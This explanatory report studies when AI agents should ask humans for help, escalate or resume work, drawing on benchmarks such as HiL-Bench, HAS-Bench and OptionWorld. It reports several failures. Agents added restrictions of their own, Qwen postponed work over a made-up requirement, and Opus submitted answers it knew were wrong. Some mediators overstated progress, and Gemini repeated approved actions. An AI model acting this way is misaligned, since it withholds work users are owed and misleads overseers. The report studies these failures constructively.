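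At step *t* the junior model produces a signal *e*(*t*), such as how uncertain it is about the next token. Developers first collect runs whose outcomes they know and estimate how common each signal is in successful runs, *f*₁, and in failed ones, *f*₀. If π is the junior model's usual success rate and *B*(*t*) its estimated chance of success after *t* signals, then

log[*B*(*t*) / (1 − *B*(*t*))] = log[π / (1 − π)] + λ(*e*(1)) + … + λ(*e*(*t*)), where λ(*e*) = log[*f*₁(*e*) / *f*₀(*e*)]

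A usual success rate of 60 per cent gives starting odds of 1.5 to 1. A signal three times as common in failed runs as in successful ones divides the odds by three, which lowers the estimated chance of success to 33 per cent. A second such signal lowers it to 14 per cent. The formula assumes that the signals are independent among runs with the same outcome. Shaikh concedes that this is false for real text, where one difficult passage can produce several related signals that the formula counts separately.

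The simpler of Shaikh's two rules, the myopic one, compares handing over now with finishing alone. The junior model escalates when

*B*(*t*) < *q* − γ/*L* + (*T* − *t*)κ/*L*

where γ is the cost of handing over, κ the cost of each further step, *T* the total number of steps and *L* the full cost of a wrong answer. At the last step this is the earlier threshold, with γ in place of *c* and *L* in place of *V* + *L*. Before then, the extra term raises the threshold, because handing over also saves the cost of the remaining steps.

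The optimal rule adds the option of taking one more step and then deciding again. If *K*(*t*, *b*) is the lowest expected cost from step *t* onwards when the estimate is *b*, then

*K*(*T*, *b*) = min{γ + (1 − *q*)*L*, (1 − *b*)*L*}

*K*(*t*, *b*) = min{γ + (1 − *q*)*L*, κ + expected *K*(*t* + 1, next estimate)} for *t* < *T*

A program can solve this by working backwards from the last step. Shaikh proves that the solution is again a threshold on the estimate at each step, although the threshold may rise or fall as the work goes on.

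The myopic and optimal rules behaved very differently in a simulation of 40,000 tasks with 40 steps each. The junior model succeeded on 60 per cent of tasks and the senior on 90 per cent. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for handing over and 0.002 for each step. The myopic threshold started at 0.828, well above the initial estimate of 0.60, so the myopic rule escalated 62 per cent of the tasks after a single step. The optimal threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, where it jumped to 0.75. Waiting for another signal was worthwhile because the penalty for each step was so small.

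| Policy in the simulation | Correct answers (%) | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Junior model only | 60.1 | 0.080 |
| Senior model only | 90.1 | 0.150 |
| Escalate at the first signal above a fixed level | 91.0 | 0.114 |
| Finish, then escalate if confidence is low | 95.9 | 0.140 |
| Myopic rule | 93.4 | 0.129 |
| Optimal rule | 96.0 | 0.111 |

Several policies beat the senior model only because the simulation gives that model the same 90 per cent chance of success on every task, however hard. The fixed level also does better than its row shows, reaching 95.6 per cent with a slightly larger budget of 0.118.

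Errors in the estimate mattered more than the choice between the better rules. For the myopic threshold, Shaikh proves that the extra loss from using an imperfect estimate is at most *L* times its average error. When 30 per cent of the failing tasks gave the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent. The escalation rate also fell, from 47 to 37 per cent, because the junior model looked confident on tasks it was about to fail.

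Good calibration alone is not enough. A model that succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks and gives every task a 60 per cent chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which tasks need help.

Shaikh also tested real models on 257 short programming tasks. The junior, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62.3 per cent, and the 7-billion-parameter senior solved 80.9 per cent. The senior solved 54 of the junior's 97 failures, so even perfect escalation could not have raised the total above 83.3 per cent. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the junior handed over 37 per cent of the tasks, on average 29 per cent of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7 per cent. Letting the junior finish every task before deciding whether to escalate took 43 per cent more tokens to reach about the same accuracy.

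This test didn't use the optimal rule, and it covered only one pair of small models on one benchmark. It also priced the senior model's tokens no higher than the junior's, so the pair's real cost would be higher than the reported figures.

A person costs far more than a larger model and takes longer to reply, which is a reason to set a lower threshold. But a person may have a fact or a permission that no model has. A larger model given record 10 would receive the same refusal, and it would be no better able to tell which of two similar suppliers the manager meant. The junior's signals may also fail to reveal a missing fact or permission, since a model can write fluently about the wrong supplier.

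### HiL-Bench: planted gaps and a simulated human

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested whether agents notice problems that should make them ask for help. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database queries from existing benchmarks and planted three to five of these problems, or "blockers", in each, 1,131 in total. Of these, 42 per cent are missing facts, 36 per cent are ambiguous requests and 22 per cent are contradictions. In one database task, the agent must count "quick pit stops", but "quick" is not defined anywhere.

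Each blocker has one exact answer, which the agent cannot find in its files or plausibly guess. The researchers kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5 per cent of the time without help and at least one model came close to 90 per cent when given all the answers.

Agents discover most blockers only during the work. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions but no access to the databases, it identified 11 per cent of the blockers, compared with 61 per cent when it could explore the databases. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the blockers.

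The agent can question a simulated human, which is a language model with a list of the blockers and their answers. If a question targets a blocker on the list, the model returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". It rejects questions that are too broad, and if a question covers two blockers, it answers only one. In a comparison with human judgements, it rejected about one valid question in eleven. A real colleague would probably be more helpful, and might mention a problem the agent hadn't asked about.

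The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks five questions about a task with four blockers. Three questions are relevant, but two of them are about the same blocker, so the agent resolves only two blockers. Its precision is 3/5 = 0.6, its recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and its Ask-F1 is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. An agent that resolved four of five blockers by asking fifty questions, only four of them relevant, would score less than 0.15.

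Ask-F1 leaves out the costs in the threshold rule. With *V* + *L* = 400 and *c* = 20, turning a wrong result into a right one is worth twenty questions, but Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally. An agent can also score well and still fail a task, because it has to resolve every blocker to complete it.

The table shows results for ten models that could ask questions. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The last three columns combine both kinds of task.

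| Model | Software tasks solved (%) | Database tasks solved (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Ask-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 27 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 39 | 36 | 50 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 39 | 40 | 49 | 44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 9 | 33 | 23 | 42 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 35 | 39 | 48 | 43 |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 0 | 29 | 62 | 29 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 17 | 53 | 25 | 34 |
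| Grok-4.20 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 28 | 23 |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 1 | 14 | 41 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2 | 5 | 56 | 18 | 28 |

When Opus 4.6 was given all the missing information at the start, it solved 69 per cent of the software tasks and 91 per cent of the database tasks. When it had to ask for that information, it solved 9 and 39 per cent respectively. According to Scale AI's public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agents were told that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask about anything they could not resolve.

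Small differences between models mean little, since the leaderboard gives margins of about ±5 points and ranks Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro equal first. GPT-5.5 is not on that leaderboard, but it scored 32 per cent on software tasks, well ahead of the other nine models. The table has no entry for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

The models went wrong in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task and usually worked from a false assumption without noticing that information was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a problem and did nothing about it. In 8 of 20 database failures that a model judge had classed as pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information, Opus submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, even though it could have asked a question.

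### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions, using 120 tasks of each kind, and tested it on 30 others. The model's reward rose by 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and fell by 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated a resolved blocker. At the end of the task, the fraction of blockers it had found was added to the reward. The agent that asked five questions would score 0.8, with 0.6 for its two useful questions, minus 0.3 for the other three, plus 0.5 for finding half the blockers.

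Training raised Ask-F1 from 18 to 46 per cent on database tasks, but the share of software tasks solved rose only from 1 to 7 per cent. A model trained on one kind of task also improved somewhat on the other, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of typical database questions.

The reward favours asking quite strongly. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 at once and another 0.25 at the end, while a useless question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15 per cent chance of finding a blocker. That threshold may suit a simulated human who never tires, but a purchasing manager would not want to answer six questions for each useful one.

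Every HiL-Bench task contains at least three blockers, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model asks when nothing is missing. AgentAbstain is a better test of needless caution because it includes solvable versions of its tasks.

### When an answer still helps

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. The researchers used 84 tasks from three benchmarks, each with some information removed. They turned off the agent's question tool and supplied the missing information in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format". They sent each message at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the usual length of a run with full instructions.

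The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over several models. "Input" means the source or location of the data, and "constraint" means a missing rule or limit.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
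| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

On MCP-Atlas, where agents use tools over 6 to 20 actions, information about the goal lost most of its value between the first two points at which it was supplied. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and without more detail the agents produced JSON. When a message asking for CSV arrived halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it arrived at 90 per cent, all three had already finished in the wrong format. In runs this short, the 10 per cent point comes after the first or second action, so the result mostly supports settling the goal before work begins.

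The threshold rule gives a rough idea of when to stop asking about the goal on MCP-Atlas. If we treat the percentages as probabilities, *p* is 0.40 throughout and *q* falls as the answer comes later. With *c* = 20 and *V* + *L* = 400, a question is worth asking if *q* is above 0.45, which it is at 10 and 30 per cent of the run but not at 50.

On the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, late answers still helped, with goal, input and constraint information all giving better results at the 90 per cent point than no information at all. Gulati and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support the claim in their summary that any clarification past the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. The only sizeable drop in their table is for input information on MCP-Atlas, from 33 to 25 per cent, and that row is based on only 28 pairs of task and model. The third benchmark, TheAgentCompany,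 adds little evidence because agents solved at most 29 per cent of its tasks even with full instructions.

In a separate test on TheAgentCompany, three models ran 100 sessions each and could decide for themselves when to ask a human. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task had something missing, so asking in half of the sessions is not obviously too often, although Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". Despite asking, GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3 per cent of its sessions and Claude in 11 per cent.

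The best time to ask is a compromise, because an agent learns more about where it needs help as it works, but the longer it waits, the more it may have to redo. Shaikh's junior model could hardly predict at the start of a run whether it would fail, but predicted this much better by the end. HiL-Bench agents found most gaps only by working. For the supplier task, the agent should confirm before it starts that "move" means copying the records and leaving the originals in place. It can wait until it reaches two similar suppliers to ask which one the manager meant, but it should ask before it writes either row.

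### How often coding agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. Experienced users also approved actions automatically in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. With experience, users seem to switch from checking each step to watching for problems.

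Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The table lists common reasons for each kind of stop, based on samples of 500,000 turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why the agent stopped | Share (%) | Why the user interrupted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32 |
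| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17 |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12 | The user wanted to take the next step | 7 |
| To get approval before an action | 11 | To change the requirements | 5 |

In nearly a third of the interruptions, users corrected the agent or gave it something it lacked and had not asked for. Another 17 per cent came from users who noticed that the agent had stalled.

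These figures cannot show whether the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features such as Plan Mode may have affected the rate. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

### Fixed and estimated triggers

A fixed trigger makes the agent ask a human whenever a specified event occurs, such as a refused permission, an irreversible action or a third failure in a row. With an estimated trigger, whether the agent asks depends on how it or another model judges the particular case.

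The main argument for fixed triggers is that they don't rely on the agent's confidence. An agent that is certain of a wrong account number won't ask for help on its own, but it will have to ask if a rule requires a person to approve every change of bank details. A manager can also read such a rule in advance and check afterwards whether the harness followed it. Irreversible actions are also fairly rare. Among nearly a million tool calls by agents that use Claude through Anthropic's API, about 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

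That average can mislead for a particular job. The supplier task requires sending at least twelve emails that can't be unsent, so under this rule the agent would interrupt the manager at least twelve times, unless one approval could cover the standard wording and the list of addresses. People stop reading requests when they get too many. Willison calls this confirmation fatigue and argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not lead to safe behaviour.

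Fixed triggers also miss problems that produce no event. If the agent misunderstands which supplier the manager meant, every tool call may succeed, and no rule about errors or permissions will apply. Triggers can also fire at the wrong time. Codex's three-turn rule, for example, delays a request for access that the first refusal already justified.

An estimated trigger can respond to such a misunderstanding and leave routine work alone. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, uses a classifier to decide which actions to block. The classifier first explains each block to the agent, which can often choose a safer step without involving the user. Cursor reports that about 7 per cent of chats in this mode lead to at least one interruption, whereas some business customers had previously seen roughly 40 per cent of actions blocked. The size of the reduction is unclear because the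 first figure counts chats and the second counts actions. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions the classifier let through.

As Shaikh's simulation showed, estimated triggers fail when an agent is confident but wrong, because it then doesn't ask for help. Most of the models tested in HiL-Bench failed to ask about more than half of the blockers, which suggests that this problem is common.

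An agent can use both kinds if it checks the fixed triggers first and applies the threshold rule to cases they don't cover. The table shows this for the supplier task.

| Situation | Trigger | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The old system refuses access to record 10 | Fixed: missing permission | Asks the administrator after the first clear refusal, however sure it is of a workaround |
| Twelve emails are ready to send | Fixed: irreversible action | Asks once for approval of the text and the addresses |
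| The import tool times out three times | Fixed: repeated failure | Stops retrying and reports the error |
| A letter could come from either of two suppliers, and a mistake would misdirect a payment | Estimated: *p* = 0.85, threshold 0.90 | Asks the clerk |
| The same letter, but a clerk will check the account number before any payment | Estimated: *p* = 0.85, threshold 0.75 | Makes the match and marks it for the clerk's check |

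In the last two rows, the company should set *V*, *L* and *c* itself. If the agent chose them, it could avoid asking a question by deciding that a wrong payment would cost little. After a few weeks, the company can compare the agent's estimates with the clerk's corrections. If the agent was right in only 70 of 100 cases where it estimated an 85 per cent chance of being right, the company should correct the estimates before it adjusts the threshold.

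## Handing over, waiting and resuming

Once the agent asks for access to record 10, an administrator has to understand the problem and solve it, perhaps days later. The administrator may never see the request, may misread it, or may grant access after the agent has stopped checking for an answer.

### The hand-over message

The administrator did not set the agent's goal and may not have heard of the migration. The message therefore has to cover the goal, what the agent has done and on what evidence, what it tried, the exact obstacle, the decision it needs, and what happens if nobody answers. Suppose the old purchasing system closes at 17:00 on day 10. The agent could write on day 2:

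> **Access to supplier record 10, needed by day 9.** The purchasing manager has asked me to copy 12 supplier records to the new system and get each supplier to confirm its bank details. Ten records are in the new system and match the originals. Nine suppliers have confirmed, and their replies are in the migration folder. When I tried to open record 10 today at 11:20, the old system returned "access denied". The same account opens record 9, so the login works. I have not tried any other way in. Could you give my account read access to record 10 until day 9, ask a colleague to copy it, or tell me that it must stay closed? If I don't get an answer, I will leave the record alone, remind you on day 4 and write to your deputy on day 5. The record will be lost if the old system closes before somebody copies it, so on day 7 I will ask the purchasing manager to postpone the closure.

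The message leaves out records 11 and 12 because the administrator can do nothing about them. It also makes it easy for the administrator to refuse, which matters if the record is locked for a good reason.

OpenAI's guide to Codex Goals suggests a shorter report for a blocked Goal, covering the paths tried, the evidence, the blocker and the next input needed. That is enough for a user who wrote the Goal and can read the conversation. An administrator outside the conversation also needs to know the purpose of the request and what will happen if they don't reply.

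### When a budget runs out

An agent may also have to hand over because it has used up its budget, even if nothing is blocking it. According to *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, the Codex harness updates its token count after each tool call. When the count reaches the budget, the harness changes the Goal's state to budget-limited and inserts a hidden message into the current turn. The message tells the model not to begin anything substantial, and to report what it has achieved, what is still unfinished or blocked, and what the user should do next.

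The limit is therefore approximate. The last tool call can overshoot it, and the summary uses tokens too. In a simulation in the Chinese-language analysis, a Goal with a budget of 5,000 tokens reached 5,600 before the wrap-up began.

A budget-limited Goal has neither succeeded nor failed. The agent may have been making progress or repeating itself, or it may have finished the work just before the limit without checking it. The user has to learn which from the summary, but the quoted prompt doesn't require the agent to give evidence in it or explain what will happen if the user does nothing. Users who want either can ask for it in the Goal.

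### What people contribute

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tests how much agents gain from different kinds of human help. It has 397 tasks in retail, telecom, airline service, coding, research and bargaining. A person can answer questions, give feedback on intermediate work, or approve or veto actions. GPT-4.1 played the person in the main experiments.

In one experiment, an agent also running on GPT-4.1 received one kind of help at a time. A task counts as "recovered" if the agent failed it alone but solved it with help.

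| What the task needs from the person | Measure | Answers only | Feedback only | Approval only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Recovered (%) | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| Authorisation | No unauthorised action (%) | 51 | 54 | 100 | 97 |
| Review of intermediate work | Recovered (%) | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| A changed goal | Recovered (%) | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |

The result is clearest in the authorisation row, where requiring approval stopped the agent from taking protected actions, but answering questions and commenting on drafts did not. An administrator can explain what record 10 contains without giving the agent permission to open it.

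The results in the other rows are less certain. The benchmark has only 18 tasks with a changed goal, so the gap between 33 and 44 per cent amounts to one or two tasks. Approval alone also recovered a third of the failures caused by missing information, although approvals are not meant to supply information. Some of those recoveries may have come from hints in the approvals or from a second attempt.

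Across five models, agents that worked with the simulated person as an equal partner had a success rate averaging 8.4 percentage points higher than agents working alone. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while the small Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.2. Part of the gain comes from the test's design, because in the service tasks the person has information that the agent needs.

More participation by the simulated person helped on average but not in every case. Wu and colleagues also had that person volunteer information at a fixed point in the coding and research tasks. GPT-4.1's success rate on coding rose from 39.1 per cent alone to 52.2 with an equal partner and 63.5 with the volunteered information. On research it rose from 13.3 to 66.7 and then 70.0. Compared with the equal partnership, the volunteered information helped the agent solve 27 tasks it had previously failed, but made it fail 13 it had previously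 solved, because the information came too early, repeated what the agent knew or distracted it.

The success rate also depended on the simulated person's personality. With the same task and permissions, switching between three personalities changed it by 63 points in bargaining and 33 in research, but by less than 7 in the service tasks. All five agent models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may use human help differently.

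### Keeping a person informed

A person who knows roughly what the agent is doing needs less explanation when a request arrives. *Just a Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes JarvisBench, which tests a second model placed between the user and the working agent. This mediator reads the agent's actions and results as they happen, answers the user's spoken questions without stopping the work, and passes advice back to the agent. It consults the user when, for example, tools fail repeatedly, progress stalls or a risky, irreversible action comes up.

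The researchers ran four agents on 34 office, search and programming tasks, with GPT-5.4 as both the mediator and the simulated expert user.

| Agent | Score alone (%) | Score with mediator (%) | Interventions in 34 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.2 | 49.1 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5 | 58.5 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.1 | 54.8 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.0 | 75.8 | 18 |

The scores rose with about one intervention per task or fewer, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the user. In one published example, an agent was about to overwrite an existing file with a new summary, and the mediator blocked it with no recorded input from the user. A fairer comparison would include a mediator that gives such warnings but never consults anyone. Chen and Chen call their results preliminary.

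Another model rated the mediators' answers to questions about progress from 1 to 5, checking each answer against the record of the agent's work. Average ratings for the five mediators ranged from 3.46 to 4.07, and the weaker mediators sometimes overstated progress. In one good example, a user asked whether the agent had found a phone that met three conditions. The mediator named the most likely candidate and said that the results so far did not confirm all three.

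### How many requests a person can handle

Language models played the users in both benchmarks, so neither can show how soon a real person stops reading carefully. Evidence from actual use is indirect. Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval in over 40 per cent of sessions could reflect justified trust, fatigue or both. It doesn't show how many manual approvals people give without reading.

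Simple queueing theory at least shows why people are tempted to skim. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and one clerk can answer μ an hour, the standard model with randomly varying answering times gives an average time from request to answer of

*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer, at 10 minutes each | At 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |
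| 5 | 1 hour | 9 minutes |
| 5.5 | 2 hours | 9 minutes |

A clerk who is busy almost all the time can cut the wait from two hours to nine minutes by giving each request half as much attention. A manager who monitors only waiting times would see this as an improvement. To check whether the clerk still reads the requests, the company could occasionally include one that should be refused, such as a letter with an altered account number.

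Collecting requests into batches reduces interruptions but makes each request wait. Let *k* be the cost of one interruption, *d* the cost of delaying one request by an hour, and *B* the hours between batches. The cost per hour is then about

*k*/*B* + λ*dB*/2

which is lowest when *B* = √(2*k*/(λ*d*)). Asking immediately costs λ*k* an hour, so batching is cheaper only if *d* is below λ*k*/2. With two requests an hour and *k* = 10, that limit is 10. If a delay costs 0.4 an hour, the best interval is five hours, and the total cost falls from 20 to 4 an hour. If a delay costs 25 an hour, the agent should ask at once.

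The formula gives every hour of delay the same weight, which is wrong near a deadline. The request about record 10 can wait for an afternoon batch on day 2 but not on day 9. The queue should therefore order requests by when an answer would stop being useful, with extra weight for those where a late answer would do serious harm. The company should set these priorities, not the agent. Low-priority requests also need a review date, or newer ones may keep pushing them back.

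### Unfinished tasks in OptionWorld

Agents also have to remember what they are waiting for. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with eight simulated lives of 60 days. Each life contains 24 problems, such as an insurer that demands a premium the user has already paid. The agent receives a general instruction to look after the user's affairs and has to find the problems in daily events and records. It may contact one person and request one confirmation per day. A problem counts as solved only if later feedback confirms that the agent resolved it or preserved a choice the user would otherwise have lost.

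Six systems went through every life three times, for a total of 3,456 attempts at individual problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 61.6 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro 48.3, Claude Fable 5.1 36.1, Qwen3.8 Max 35.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.7 and Grok 4.6 23.6. Astra ran in the Codex harness, while the other five used a shared one that started a new conversation each day and carried over notes and feedback. Astra's lead may therefore be partly due to its harness.

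Of the 2,096 failures, the researchers set aside 160 that resulted only from normal limits, such as quotas. Language models proposed a main cause for each of the other 1,936, and human reviewers checked every one.

| Main problem | Failures | Share of 1,936 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not obtain, combine or retain the facts | 584 | 30.2 |
| The agent did not take or adapt an available action | 412 | 21.3 |
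| The agent added a restriction of its own | 366 | 18.9 |
| The agent relied on a wrong or outdated state | 123 | 6.4 |
| The agent carried out the action incorrectly | 39 | 2.0 |
| The record did not establish a cause | 412 | 21.3 |

The mix of failures varied widely between systems. Failure to take or adapt an action accounted for 47.7 per cent of Grok's classified failures. Self-imposed restrictions accounted for 29.8 per cent of Qwen's but only 2.4 per cent of Astra's.

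Forgetting explains only part of this. In 1,038 of the 2,096 failures, the agent had obtained all the key facts before the deadline. For the five systems in the shared harness, the researchers also checked the model's last input before the deadline in two of the three runs. That input still contained the key facts in 460 of 1,295 failures (35.5 per cent).

In one case, Gemini detected that the times of an inspection and a pickup overlapped. It tried to ask about this on day 10, but the contact was unavailable. By day 15 the contact was available again, so the agent's record of the obstacle was stale. The agent still had the facts, but it did not return to the question before the deadline on day 22.

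Qwen put off a retry because of a requirement it had made up. On day 19, the simulation rejected its request for a rent review because the evidence did not match the procedure. The rejection did not require another record, but Qwen guessed that one was missing and saved a note to retry after "a companion entry". On day 24, it reported that it had not retried because no such entry had arrived.

Agents did much better when a reply told them exactly what to do next. In all 225 cases where the reply specified a correction and left time to make it, the agents followed up before the deadline, and they solved the problem in 200 of them. The record for a waiting task should therefore contain a specific condition for trying again, as well as its review date.

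The record should also let a later session distinguish what somebody told the agent from what the agent inferred. Zhang and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3-Max, a false note that it must not contact anyone about a problem. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with the note unchanged, and in all 60 after the researchers corrected it. For record 10, "the old system answered 'access denied'" is a fact, while "the record is under investigation" would be a guess.

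### When nobody answers

A request needs a schedule that leaves time for the work after the answer. If the deadline is *D*, the work takes *w*, and each of *n* recipients gets *r* to reply, the agent should send the first request no later than

*D* − *w* − *nr*

For record 10, *D* is the end of day 10. With one day for copying and two days each for the administrator and the deputy, the agent has to ask by the end of day 5. Asking on day 2 leaves some slack.

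| Day | What the agent does if it has no answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | Sends the request to the administrator |
| 3 | Checks for a reply |
| 4 | Sends a reminder with the deadline in the first line |
| 5 | Sends the full request to the deputy and tells the administrator |
| 7 | Asks the purchasing manager to postpone closing the old system |
| 9 | Lets the request expire, reports record 10 as unresolved and leaves it locked |

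In OptionWorld, timely follow-up affected whether agents met their deadlines. Claude Fable 5.1 asked for confirmation about a care allowance on day 27, followed up on day 29 after hearing nothing, and finished on day 30, a week before the deadline. In the overlapping appointments case, the researchers restarted Gemini from day 15 with a reminder to review its unfinished work. It made the inquiry in one of three attempts, but only on day 22, and carried out the approved solution on day 27, five days too late.

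The deputy is there in case the administrator does not reply. If the administrator refuses, the agent should not ask the deputy in the hope of a different answer. The expiry date prevents a late approval from starting an action that nobody wants any more.

An agent should never treat a human's silence as permission, but doing nothing isn't always safe either. The safest default is usually a reversible step that the agent is already allowed to take and that keeps the other choices open.

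| Unanswered question | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent open record 10? | Leave it locked and ask the manager to postpone the closure | The agent has no permission, but closing the system would destroy the record |
| May the agent send the emails to suppliers? | Do not send them | Nobody can unsend them |
| Is supplier 12's account number right? | Mark it unconfirmed so that payments wait | A late payment is easier to repair than one to a stranger |
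| Which date format should the report use? | Use the company's usual one and mention it | Anyone can change it later |

OptionWorld has a similar case, in which one pension record showed seven years of service and another showed none. In two of three runs, DeepSeek used a reversible procedure to preserve the service record without deciding which entry was right. In the third run, it waited for more information and missed the deadline.

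### Checking before work resumes

If the deputy grants access on day 6, the agent's notes still describe the situation on day 2, so the agent should check them against the current situation before it copies anything.

| What may have changed | What the agent checks |
|---|---|
| The obstacle | Whether its account can now open record 10 |
| The goal | Whether the manager still wants the record moved |
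| The work | Whether a colleague has already copied it |
| The permission | What the deputy allowed, and until when |
| The source | Whether anybody has edited the original since day 2 |

If the user edits a Codex Goal, the harness inserts a message to tell the model that the new objective replaces the old one. According to the Chinese-language analysis, the model should also avoid work that serves only the old objective. For example, if the manager removes record 10 from the migration, the agent should tell the administrator's office that it is withdrawing its request, because nobody else will and the deputy might unlock the record for no reason.

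The check for finished work matters because agents sometimes repeat work they have already done. In OptionWorld, the simulation rejected 106 repeated operations on 69 problems the agent had already dealt with. Gemini accounted for 59 of the 69 problems. In one run it carried out an approved action on day 6, learned on day 7 that the action had worked, then tried to use the same approval again on days 7, 9 and 13. The simulation blocked the repeats, but a real purchasing system might create a second row.

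A stored task can also expire during a long wait, and even if an MCP server still holds it, an answer may arrive too late to have any effect. Model Context Protocol's implementation guide tells servers to acknowledge answers with an empty result, but to ignore answers to unknown or already settled requests. The acknowledgement alone therefore doesn't show that the deputy's approval had any effect, so a client that forwards the approval should read the task's state again. If the task has gone, the agent has to check whether it had already copied anything, then start a new one from the agent's own record.

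A user's answer may also leave the agent's question unresolved. In two OptionWorld runs, Astra found one record that gave day 21 and another that gave day 26. It acknowledged that nothing showed which was right, proposed day 21, obtained the user's approval and changed the entry. The user had the authority to approve the change, but the approval did not establish which date was correct.

Once the agent has copied record 10 and compared the fields, the record is no longer blocked, but C(10) is still false because the supplier has not confirmed its bank details. The agent becomes the owner again, writes to the supplier and sets a new review date. The record can be closed once the clerk has matched the reply to the account number.
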